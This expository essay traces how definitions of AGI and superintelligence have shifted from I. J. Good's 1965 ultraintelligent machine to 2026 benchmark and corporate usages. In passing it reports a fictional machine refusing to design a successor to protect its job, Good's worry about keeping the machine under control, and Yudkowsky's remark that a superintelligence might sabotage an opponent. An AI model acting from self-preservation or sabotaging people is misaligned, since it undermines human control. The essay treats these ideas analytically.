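# What "artificial general intelligence" means: how its definitions have changed since I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine of 1965

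## What a definition of machine intelligence has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine with broad, roughly human-level ability. Superintelligence is an intellect far above human level in all or nearly all domains. The idea behind both terms goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Several AI companies now say they intend to build AGI, and some people hold that it already exists. METR's *AGI*, a briefing by a research organisation that tests AI models, gives the common meaning as a system that equals or beats people at the vast majority of cognitive tasks, but warns that definitions vary. They vary so much that two people who agree on every fact about a machine can still disagree about whether it is AGI.

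### Narrow and general systems

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it could not play draughts or write a letter. Deep Blue was a narrow system because it could do only the one task it was built for. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is general, at least by comparison, because the same program can translate a recipe, explain a proof, write software and draft a complaint to a landlord.

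Generality is the range of tasks that a system can handle or learn, which is separate from how well it does any one of them. Deep Blue played superb chess but was built for nothing else, while the first popular chatbots handled a wide range of tasks, often with mediocre results. A definition of AGI has to address both the range implied by "general" and the skill implied by "human-level".

### Four choices

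In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) finds at least three hidden parameters in the definition "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. Anyone who defines AGI makes these three choices, explicitly or by default, after first choosing what counts as an achievement at all.

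Many popular definitions are based on results. A tester gives the system a task and compares its output with a person's. Other definitions are based on learning. François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, proposed in 2019 that a system's intelligence is its "skill-acquisition efficiency", a phrase quoted in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). By this measure, a student who earns a certain mark in Spanish after three months of lessons does much better than one who earns the same mark after three years, though their results are equal. A third group of definitions uses economic criteria, either the work a system can do, as in OpenAI's charter, or some wider effect, such as world economic growth of 10% a year.

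Each of these measures has problems. Counting outputs leaves out the resources used to produce them, according to *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026). The meaning of "learning" is also unclear, since people disagree about whether it includes a chatbot picking up a task from a few examples typed into the conversation. Economic effect depends partly on things outside the machine. Aguilera Briones points out that a firm may replace a worker with a system because the system is cheap, whether or not it matches anything in the worker's mind.

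The comparison class is the group of people against whom the tester measures the machine, and the choice of group can greatly change how hard the standard is to meet. The median adult cannot translate Finnish into Swahili at all, so almost any attempt beats the median adult, but a professional translator is much harder to beat. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human" is not a proper yardstick, because people differ in schooling, culture and tools and nobody has agreed on a list of tasks. That is a good reason to specify which humans are meant, but a tester can still pick a group and measure it. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the well-educated individual as its standard and excludes the pooled knowledge of all such individuals. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report from ARC Prize, the organisation that runs Chollet's tests, uses a sample of about 500 members of the public,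 whom the testers did not select for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level of the test is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. This excludes players who gave up, so the standard is probably higher than the whole sample would have set.

A definition that requires breadth has to settle which tasks to leave out. The "coffee test", often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Many later definitions require no physical tasks. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains that common definitions dropped the physical world once it was obvious that machines would go on struggling to handle objects, and that AGI came to mean what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.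 The boundary between narrow and general is unsettled even for mental tasks. Researchers at Google DeepMind sorted systems into these two categories in 2023 but did not say how many tasks separate them. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to the two-way split in 2025 and proposed five levels of generality, the highest of which covers the whole range of human cognitive tasks.

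A definition also has to settle how far strengths in some areas can make up for gaps in others. Suppose a test covers ten areas of ability. One system scores 50% in all ten, and another scores 100% in five and zero in the other five. Both have a plain average of 50%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) replaces the plain average with a family of averages, with an exponent that sets how much strengths can offset gaps. With an exponent of one half, the scorer takes the square root of each score, averages the roots and squares the result. The even system keeps its 50%, and the uneven one falls to 25%. Which exponent is right depends on what one wants "general" to mean.

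Finally, a definition has to specify what tools, time, money and human help the machine is allowed during a test. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, students worked with pen and paper, while AI companies tried their models on what Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* calls a computerized approximation of the exam. Smaller differences can also change the result. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. ARC Prize tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on it with two harnesses, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model selects. Its best score was 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long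 histories.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores of 70.3% and 100% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Cost is another condition. The two best GPT-6 Astra runs cost about $26,000 and $19,000 for a whole set of games, while the human players received roughly $13 for each game they attempted. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions. One could fairly reply that people keep their train of thought between moves, so a machine should too.

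### Referents and operational definitions

The referent of a term is the thing, or class of things, that it picks out. A name such as "Barack Obama" refers to one particular man. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003), philosophers usually take a description to pick out whatever fits it in the situation under discussion. "The world's tallest building" picked out the Empire State Building in 1950 and the Burj Khalifa in 2020, although the meaning of the words had not changed. "AGI" works like a description. Nobody has pointed to a particular machine and given it that name, so the term covers whatever machines meet the conditions a given speaker has in mind. Aguilera Briones holds that it has no single referent that is both shared and stable. The referent might not be shared, because speakers have different classes of machines in mind, or it might not be stable,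 because the membership of a shared class shifts even though the machines themselves stay the same.

An operational definition states the test or measurement used to decide whether a term applies. The American physicist Percy Bridgman made the idea famous in 1927, with length as his main example. People measure a table with a ruler, but they calculate the distance to the Moon from the time light takes to go there and back. Bridgman concluded that two sets of operations strictly define two concepts, though scientists may use one name for both if the methods give the same numbers wherever both work. Philosophers now commonly regard Bridgman's view as too extreme a theory of meaning, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), but it is still useful to check whether the methods agree where both work.

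Definitions of AGI can disagree about whether the same system qualifies. Aguilera Briones used several families of definition to judge a claim common in 2023–2025, that the systems of the time were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Definitions based on task performance could support the claim, but those based on a full profile of mental abilities or on efficiency at learning did not. Under a definition based on replacing workers, the claim could not be judged without evidence about jobs. The individual verdicts carry little weight today because one author did all the scoring and the systems are now old. The disagreement among the definitions is still informative because all of them were applied to the same systems.

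### Four ways for a word to be slippery

The word "general" is vague, meaning that it has borderline cases. No particular number of tasks marks the point where a system stops being narrow. "Tall" is vague in the same way. A man whose height is 1.8 metres is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* points out that no investigation could settle the matter. People can still draw a line, as a law does when it counts everyone under eighteen as a child. Such a line is a decision, and others can judge it by how simple and useful it is and how well it respects the clear cases.

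A word is ambiguous when it has more than one meaning. "Child" can mean a son or daughter, or a young person. A woman of sixty is a child in the first sense but not in the second, and she is not a borderline case of either. To remove the ambiguity, the speaker only has to say which meaning is intended. "Intelligent" is ambiguous in the same way if one person uses it to mean getting good results and another uses it to mean learning quickly.

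Some words are relative: whether they apply depends on the time or place. A Spaniard is a foreigner in Lisbon but not in Madrid, even though "foreigner" has one meaning and a sharp boundary. "Valuable work" is also relative, because the work that employers will pay for differs between countries and decades. Naming the place and year solves this problem, but it doesn't remove vagueness. "Tall for a jockey" is clearer than "tall", but some jockeys will still be borderline cases.

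Contested words are harder to deal with. Two sisters dividing an inheritance may agree that one of them nursed their father for ten years, but disagree about whether equal shares would be fair. Both know the facts and understand the word "fair", but one gives more weight to equality and the other to what each has earned. More facts may narrow their disagreement but won't necessarily end it, because they disagree about what matters. The philosopher W. B. Gallie built a theory of concepts like fairness.

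### One machine, two verdicts

A hypothetical system called Ledger drafts contracts, closes company accounts, maintains software and runs months-long projects, all at an expert level. Given the rules of a card game invented the week before, it plays five hundred hands without improving, while a twelve-year-old plays the game well after an afternoon.

METR uses AGI to mean "AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level". By this definition, Ledger is AGI if it can do a wide enough range of office work. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can", and Ledger is not close to meeting that definition. Both definitions are reasonable. A labour ministry that wants to know whose jobs are at risk has good reason to use METR's, while an engineer deciding whether to trust a system in an unforeseen situation has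 good reason to prefer ARC Prize's. More testing would not settle which definition to use, because people who use either one already agree on how Ledger performed on the contracts and in the card game.

A system like Ledger may not be possible. Long projects raise new problems, and a system that cannot learn a card game would presumably have trouble with some of them. Today's best models are not like Ledger, since their scores on ARC-AGI-3 show that they do learn new games. But the doubt about Ledger is a guess about which abilities go together. If the guess is correct, the two definitions will pick out the same machines in practice, much as the ruler and the light beam give the same length, but someone will have to show that they do.

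The contradiction comes from ambiguity rather than vagueness, because Ledger is a clear case under both definitions. The contradiction disappears once each side says what it means by "AGI". The two sides may then disagree about which definition the term should have, which would make the term contested. The choice matters to people who write regulations or contracts around "AGI".

Anyone comparing definitions, from Good's in 1965 to those of 2026, can put the same questions to each:

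- Does it measure results, learning or economic effect?
- With which people, if any, does it compare the machine?
- How many kinds of task does it cover, and may strength in one make up for weakness in another?
- What tools, time, money and human help may the machine have?
- Is there a test that a machine could fail, and who decides whether it has passed?
- Would it still pick out the same machines if the world changed around them and they did not?
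- When it clashes with another definition over a particular machine, do the two sides disagree about the machine, about the meaning of a word, or about what matters?

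## Good's ultraintelligent machine of 1965

In 1955 John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", and several colleagues proposed a summer workshop on the subject at Dartmouth College. They started from the conjecture, quoted in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025), that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could in principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. The conjecture covers every feature of intelligence but doesn't specify how intelligent the machine must be, so a machine that simulated all the features of a slow learner's mind would confirm it as well as one that simulated Einstein's.

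Herbert Simon went further in a 1957 talk, which he and Allen Newell published the next year. He said that machines that think, learn and create already existed. He predicted that in "a visible future" the range of problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". This too is a claim about breadth, with no standard for how well the machine must solve the problems. Muehlhauser (2016) notes that Simon gave no date for this prediction, though in the same talk he predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years.

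In 1960 Simon made a related prediction, that machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do" within twenty years. But he expected people to keep the jobs in which they compared best with machines, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving others face to face.

### The definition

McCarthy and Simon aimed to match human ability, while I. J. Good was interested in a machine that far exceeded it. Good was a British mathematician. Banks (1996) describes him in *A Conversation with I. J. Good* as the main statistician in codebreaking teams led by Alan Turing and others at Bletchley Park during the Second World War.

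Good had put the idea in print six years before his 1965 paper. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the text of a lecture at IBM, Good (1959) imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that was "good enough" to design an even better one. An "explosion" would follow, in which machines took over all the problems of science and technology and people no longer needed to work. Good thought this could end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. "Good enough" is a poor definition because it identifies the machine by the effect Good was predicting, so nobody could tell whether a machine met it without waiting for the explosion.

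*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." A few pages later, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine, which he had not done in the lecture, as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

Good's definition requires the machine to do every intellectual activity far better than the best human at that activity. It must prove theorems far better than the best mathematician and write sonnets far better than the best poet, although no person has ever been both. Strength in one area cannot make up for weakness in another. Ledger, the imaginary office system that learns a card game more slowly than a twelve-year-old, would fail however good its contracts were.

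"Far surpass" is vague, since Good didn't say by how much. Some activities also limit how well anyone can do. Two careful adults playing noughts and crosses will always draw, and no machine can do far better than a person who never loses. Read literally, the definition would therefore rule out every possible machine, so Good presumably meant only activities in which there is room to do better.

"Intellectual activities" excludes running and lifting, but Good did not say where the boundary lies. Surgery is harder to classify, since it takes both judgement and a steady hand. Good expected the machine to translate languages, write fine prose and poetry at high speed, and teach its own instructor, among other things. He thought that a machine that was "somewhat of a robot" would be easier to educate, but his definition did not require a body.

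Good compared the machine with individuals when he wrote "any man however clever." A thousand engineers in one company can design things that none of them could design alone, and a machine might far surpass each of them without matching the company. Good also left open what tools the clever man may use. He expected that, until an ultraintelligent machine existed, the best intellectual feats would perhaps come from people and computers working very closely together, with the computer supplying speed and accuracy and the person imagination. If the clever man may use a computer, the standard gets harder to meet as computers improve, and if that computer may itself be an ultraintelligent machine, no other machine of the same quality can far surpass him.

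### From the definition to the explosion

Good defined the ultraintelligent machine in strong terms because his argument depended on them. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so he reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. He wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

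Good's definition requires the machine to surpass even the cleverest people at every intellectual activity, which ensures that it could outdo the best machine designers. A weaker definition would not ensure this. Most adults cannot design a computer, so a machine that only matched the median adult at everything could not design one either. A machine that beat the experts at most intellectual activities might still be bad at designing machines.

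A machine that far surpassed people at designing intelligent machines could start an intelligence explosion even if it were bad at poetry. Good's other conclusion, that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", depends more on the breadth of his definition. If people were still better than the machine at inventing medicines, they would have a reason to keep inventing them, at least until a later machine overtook them.

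In an article for Gizmodo, the writer James Barrat calls Good's argument a "simple and elegant proof". It isn't a proof as it stands, because the definition carries the argument only one step. Suppose that people have built an ultraintelligent machine and that it is the best machine they can design. It far surpasses them at design, so it can presumably design a better one. (Even this assumes that a machine that outdoes every single designer also outdoes the team that built it.) After that the definition is no further help, because it compares machines only with people, and the question is now how much one machine can improve on another. To get from a single improvement to an explosion, Good needs further premises:

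- People can build an ultraintelligent machine in the first place.
- The "better" machines are better at designing machines, and not just cheaper or more reliable.
- Levels of intelligence far above the first machine's are possible.
- Improvements do not become harder to find faster than the machines become better at finding them.
- Shortages of materials, energy, factories and time for experiments do not hold the process up for long.
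- The machines actually do the design work, either because they want to or because people can make them.

The premise about the difficulty of further improvements is the most doubtful. Suppose ability can be measured on a scale and the first machine designs a successor 10% more able than itself. If every later machine does the same, the fiftieth successor will be about 117 times as able as the first machine. But if each gain is half the one before (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), ability will level off about 21% above the first machine's. The first machine could be ultraintelligent in either case. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, begins *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with Good's paragraph and treats the size of the gains from this kind of repeated improvement as an open problem.

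The premise about materials is doubtful too. Good's definition covers only intellect, so a machine could satisfy it and still have to wait two years for a factory to make its successor's parts. A very clever designer could shorten the wait by planning fewer experiments or making better use of existing hardware, but by how much depends on physics and manufacturing.

Good considered whether the machine would cooperate. He mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could gradually improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. This addresses the fear of being replaced, but a machine might have other reasons to refuse. He also qualified his remark about the last invention with the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

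### The price in keynes

Good defined the machine without mentioning value or work, unlike later definitions such as the one in OpenAI's charter, which refers to "economically valuable work". He discussed the machine's worth separately, because it would be very expensive to build and he wanted to know how much it would be sensible to spend.

As his unit he took the economist John Maynard Keynes. An author named Carter had estimated Keynes's value to the world as at least 100,000 million pounds, and Good called this amount a keynes. He thought it might not be extravagant to value an ultraintelligent machine at a megakeynes, but he doubted that anyone would put up more than a millikeynes to build it. In pounds, the amounts are:

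- One keynes is £100,000 million, or £10¹¹.
- One megakeynes is a million keynes, or £10¹⁷.
- One millikeynes is a thousandth of a keynes, or £10⁸, which is £100 million.

The project breaks even when the chance of success multiplied by the machine's value equals the cost. Dividing the cost of £10⁸ by the value of £10¹⁷ gives a chance of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

Good gave his own figure for the chance that would justify the spending, but the online transcription of his paper garbles it as "about 108", followed by a note to check the superscript. Neither 108 nor 10⁸ can be a probability, since both are greater than 1. If the transcription has lost a minus sign, Good wrote 10⁻⁸, or one chance in a hundred million. That is ten times the break-even chance, and it would give an expected return of £1,000 million on an outlay of £100 million. This reading is a guess, and the figure needs checking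 against a scan of the printed page before anyone quotes it.

Good estimated that simulating a whole brain would cost about a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars for each artificial neuron. The most he thought anyone would pay was a millikeynes, or $280 million at the exchange rate of the time, $2.80 to the pound. The simulation would have cost more than 350 times that amount.

The sum also leaves out Good's own caveat that the machine would be worth far more than a keynes but "the sign is uncertain", since the human race might become redundant. Suppose a successful project has a 60% chance of producing a machine worth a megakeynes and a 40% chance of producing one that does a megakeynes of harm. The average value is then a fifth of a megakeynes, and the break-even chance of success rises to five in a billion. If good and bad outcomes are equally likely, the average is zero, and no chance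 of success would justify the spending.

The uncertain sign of the machine's value is also the clearest evidence that Good did not define the machine by that value. A machine that far surpassed everyone intellectually would still be ultraintelligent even if it ruined the world and so had negative value.

### Bowden's objection

In August 1962 the British scientist B. V. Bowden said on television that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine "capable only of ordinary intellectual attainments" would be uneconomical. But he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build such a machine could build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost. He thought Bowden had overlooked the intelligence explosion.

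Good gave no calculation to support the doubling. Muehlhauser quotes a 1962 paper in which Good reasoned in a similar way. Good suggested that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times more, but "a further small percentage increase in cost" would yield the baby Newton and better. This reasoning has some merit within the human range. Newton's brain presumably needed about as much food as his neighbours' brains did, so large differences in achievement can require few extra resources. But a machine that far surpasses Newton is outside that range, and Good's own step from the lizard to the baby shows that moving up a level can be very expensive.

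Good probably conceded too much to Bowden. Each new human worker needs some twenty years of upbringing and education, but people can copy a program as often as they like. If a human-level machine were cheap enough to run, it would be well worth having even if no intelligence explosion followed.

The exchange helps explain why Good saw little need to define a human-level machine. He thought what people now call AGI would be poor value for money and a stage that would soon be over. In the 1959 lecture he had guessed that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size", so there would be only a very short time between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. The philosopher David Chalmers later formalised Good's argument, in a version that *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"* summarises. Chalmers uses separate names for human-level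 AI and AI above that level, so the step from one to the other, which Good covered with "double the cost", needs its own defence.

### Does the list of activities grow?

People invent new intellectual activities all the time, and Good proposed one in the same paper. He complained that a chess program could sometimes beat a grandmaster with a stored opening trap, which would be "a hollow victory". He therefore suggested "randomized chess", in which the players shuffle White's back row before the game, keeping the bishops on opposite colours, and set up Black's pieces as a mirror image. There are 2,880 such arrangements, or 1,440 if left-right reflections count as the same, so memorised openings are of little use.

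Suppose a machine far surpassed everyone at every intellectual activity people practised in 1965, and people then took up randomized chess and beat it. If Good's phrase "all the intellectual activities" means those practised in 1965, the machine remains ultraintelligent however many new activities people beat it at. If the phrase means those practised at the time of judging, the machine is no longer ultraintelligent, even though it has not changed.

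Good's wording is strong enough to avoid most of this problem. Learning a new game is an intellectual activity, and people were already learning new games in 1965. A machine that far surpasses everyone at learning will overtake the best human players of randomized chess soon after they start. If it doesn't, it wasn't ultraintelligent even by the 1965 list. Good recognized this connection, noting that people sometimes define intelligence as the ability to adapt to new circumstances. The inventor of a game may have a short head start, but otherwise adding new activities to the list changes little about which machines qualify.

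Some activities might prevent any machine from meeting Good's definition. If writing a truthful memoir of one's own childhood is an intellectual activity, a machine that had no childhood cannot do it, let alone far surpass the best human memoirist.

The definition's breadth makes it stable but hard to apply. If any person can keep up with the machine in even one intellectual activity, the machine is not ultraintelligent, but no finite number of tests can show that it is. This would be a serious fault in a contract or a law, but it mattered less to Good, who wanted a premise for an argument and did not propose a test.

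### Good's forecasts

In the 1959 lecture, Good guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, if it came within the next hundred years at all. That gives a range of 13 to 30 years, or roughly 1972 to 1989. In 1962, according to Muehlhauser, he guessed that the explosive development in science would come in 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. Good made both forecasts before he wrote the 1965 definition, so neither was about a machine that met it.

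In his 1965 paper, Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. By 1970 he had settled on "c. 1994 ± 10", which Muehlhauser reads as pushing the date back. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), Good suggested starting an association to deal with the machine's dangers.

Good predicted how people would build intelligent machines more accurately than when. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use a very large artificial neural network, to learn partly from positive and negative reinforcement, and to be very good with language. Today's leading AI systems fit this description. His forecast of such a machine in the twentieth century was clearly wrong by his own strict definition. In 2000 a computer could beat the world chess champion, but no machine could hold an ordinary conversation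 as well as a child.

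## From ultraintelligence to superintelligence

Later writers kept Good's idea but replaced his term "ultraintelligent". The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted Good's definition in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and predicted "entities with greater than human intelligence". He said he would be surprised if they arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave no definition of his own, and "greater than human" doesn't specify how much greater or in what abilities.

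Good wrote about a machine, but Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence, three of which involve people. A computer might become superhumanly intelligent by itself, or a large network might do so together with its users. People might work so closely with computers that they count as superhumanly intelligent themselves, or biologists might improve the human brain.

Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-level mind running very fast. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers, and so has more than eleven days to consider each second of their conversation. "Strong superhumanity" is a better kind of mind, though Vinge admitted that it was hard to describe. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of experience, would ever reach a human insight. He thought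 most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind.

### Bostrom's definitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and counts creativity in science, wisdom and skill with people among those fields. It does not have to be a computer or be conscious. *FAQ*, an email Bostrom wrote the same year, includes an enhanced human brain among the possibilities.

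Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the word famous. Its best-known definition, which Bostrom called tentative, is an intellect that far exceeds "the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in *AI as IA*, a 2025 paper on using AI to enhance human abilities). This definition replaces the "best human brains" of the 1998 version with "humans". If "humans" meant typical adults, the standard would be far lower, since a machine could greatly exceed the typical adult at physics and still be a poor physicist.

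Bostrom probably did not intend this, because elsewhere in the book he says that superintelligences "greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains", a wording he conceded was vague (quoted in Wilks, 2019). The computer scientist Yorick Wilks, who quotes the passage in a Gresham College lecture, explains that the definition has to cover many domains because computers have long beaten people in narrow ones such as arithmetic and chess.

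But "many" is much weaker than "virtually all". In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) judge that current models are already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI. An enthusiast could argue that those models qualify under "many very general cognitive domains", but not under "virtually all domains of interest".

### "All", "virtually all" and "optimal"

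No machine can meet Good's standard at noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), where even perfect play only draws against a careful opponent. Eliezer Yudkowsky dealt with this problem in an entry for Arbital, an online encyclopedia. Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, grades a machine's performance in any one class of problems:

- Optimal: no improvement is possible.
- Strongly superhuman: well ahead of every human.
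- Weakly superhuman: usually ahead of every human, and always ahead of most of them.
- Par-human: roughly level with most people, with some strengths and some weaknesses.
- Subhuman: behind most people.

Yudkowsky defines a superintelligence as "either 'strongly superhuman', or else at least 'optimal', across all cognitive domains". A machine that always draws at noughts and crosses meets this standard in that domain because its play is perfect. He adds that a superintelligence with a strong goal of winning a real game might sabotage its opponent, since the real world allows more actions than the board does.

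Bostrom's "virtually all" solves the same problem by letting the machine fall short in a few domains for any reason. Yudkowsky allows this only where improvement is impossible, which leaves cases just short of perfection unclear. Suppose the best proofreader finds 998 of every 1,000 misprints and a machine finds 999. The machine is not optimal, and whether it is strongly superhuman depends on the measure, because it misses half as many misprints but finds only one more per 1,000. Bostrom's wording avoids having to settle such a case, but it doesn't specify how many of them a machine may fail.

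It is also unclear how to count domains. Suppose a machine greatly exceeds everyone in 19 of 20 domains, and the exception is dealing with people. That is 95%, which might be "virtually all". If we divide dealing with people into ten domains, such as teaching, negotiating and comforting the bereaved, the same machine greatly exceeds everyone in only 19 of 29, or 66%.

Bostrom's phrase "of interest" also leaves open whose interest counts. A general and a hospice nurse would list different domains, and the definition provides no way to choose between their lists. Genewein and colleagues refer to domains of "human interest and activity", which excludes machines' own interests but doesn't settle disagreements among people. They also mention the option of measuring intelligence on tasks of "current and future human interest". Including future interests means the list doesn't change when people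 take up a new hobby, but nobody can write out the full list today.

A rough list of abilities may be enough for Bostrom's purpose. He wanted to know what would happen if something far more capable than people existed, and science, strategy and persuasion matter more to that question than crossword puzzles do. A regulator deciding whether a particular machine was a superintelligence would need a precise list.

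A chess engine is strongly superhuman at chess but useless at nearly everything else, so it fails every definition that requires breadth, whatever the wording. Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, for this reason. Bostrom did allow for what *AI as IA* (2025) describes as "domain-specific" superintelligences, which vastly surpass people in one area and cannot work outside it. A chess engine qualifies as one of these, but a program that plays perfect noughts and crosses does not, because a careful child plays just as well.

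### Speed, collective and quality

Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence "can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster" (Pablo, *Speed superintelligence*, Effective Altruism Forum wiki). A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent" (Pablo and Leo, *Quality superintelligence*). A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing mind or organisation across many very general domains. The speed form corresponds to Vinge's weak superhumanity, and the quality form is close to his strong superhumanity.

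Suppose someone runs a million copies of a mind with the abilities of the median adult, each a million times faster than a brain. The system has speed and numbers, but at first its thinking is no higher in quality than that adult's. It would easily win any contest that rewards quick work, and it could check every contract in a country in a morning. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, explains how the advantages of speed and numbers differ. A person running ten times faster finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one would. Groups also benefit from the variety of their members, but the copies would be identical at first.

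Whether the copies greatly exceed the best humans in virtually all domains depends on how far extra time can make up for a lack of talent. A median adult with eleven days for each chess move might still lose to a grandmaster. But a copy could spend an hour of outside time studying chess, which would give it 114 years of practice. If most of the difference between an ordinary adult and a great mathematician comes from training, the copies could soon overtake the mathematician. If much of it comes from abilities that practice cannot supply, they might resemble Vinge's dog, and a "speed superintelligence" would then not meet Bostrom's general definition of superintelligence.

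Bostrom argued that each form could eventually produce the others, so that fast minds, for example, could design better ones. This prediction resembles Good's intelligence explosion. Even if it is correct and the copies could build a superintelligence, they might not be one yet.

It is less clear whether companies and the scientific community count as superintelligences. A large company can design and manufacture an airliner, which no individual could do alone. In 1998 Bostrom denied that such groups are superintelligences, because he thought they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single brain does. He noted that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". A company can have a spokesperson, but that is one employee talking with little help from the rest of the company. *Superintelligence 5* makes a similar point with the example of a shop assistant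 who stops a thief. The company may have planned its security cleverly over many months, but it does no extra thinking at that moment.

The other half of Bostrom's argument is weaker, because he allowed that a superintelligence might be "an ensemble of networked computers" but did not explain why networked computers can form an intellect while networked people cannot.

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* excludes companies for another reason. An agent is "instrumentally efficient" relative to people if nobody can think of a strategy that would serve its goals better than the one it picks. Companies fail this test, since a share price often jumps when a company drops a policy that investors already knew was a mistake. But the test is very strict. According to the entry, the chess programs of the time were far better than any human player and still made some moves that a person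 could rightly call mistakes. So a company could make visible blunders and still be better than individuals overall. A commenter on the entry also objected that neither a system's dangers nor its economic value changes suddenly when it becomes smarter than people in every way.

In 2014 Bostrom set a higher standard for groups than for single machines. To count as a collective superintelligence, a group has to vastly outperform the organisations of the early twenty-first century. He accepted that, by comparison with the people of the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago, modern humanity might seem close to superintelligent. His definition excludes existing companies, but it also creates a double standard, because a machine has to outperform individuals, while a group that outperforms every individual still has to outperform other groups.

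Genewein and colleagues require an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. For example, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, and require the machine to do better in a tenth of the time or less. With 20,000 experts, that means surpassing the results of 200,000 person-years of work within a year.

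The experts may use only the technology of 2010. Without such a limit, the authors point out, people could in theory match any ASI by building one and asking it for the answer. The date also settles what tools the clever man may use, which Good left open. The choice of 2010 is arbitrary, but it keeps the standard from rising as computers improve.

A machine could be ultraintelligent by Good's definition, which compares it only with individuals, and still fall well short of this one.

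### The word in campaigns, companies and government

While researchers were making the standard for superintelligence stricter, the word was also becoming a slogan. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Its preamble describes systems that would "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is the older meaning, close to Bostrom's 1998 definition. It describes a finished machine, however, and a ban on development also needs a way to identify prohibited projects before they succeed.

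Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that the company wanted to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone. He described an assistant that knows its users well and helps them pursue their goals. "Personal" describes whom the system serves, and Zuckerberg did not say how capable it must be. His description could therefore fit a good assistant that is worse than its user at most things, as well as a true superintelligence.

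The stronger meaning is still used at the same company. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, who doubted that people could control a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field".

Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, announced a "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025. He meant very advanced AI that always serves people, stays within limits and tends to specialise in particular problems. One of his examples was a medical system that diagnoses at expert level. Bostrom's "domain-specific" superintelligences are some precedent for using the term without requiring breadth, but they would vastly surpass human specialists, while a system at expert level only equals them.

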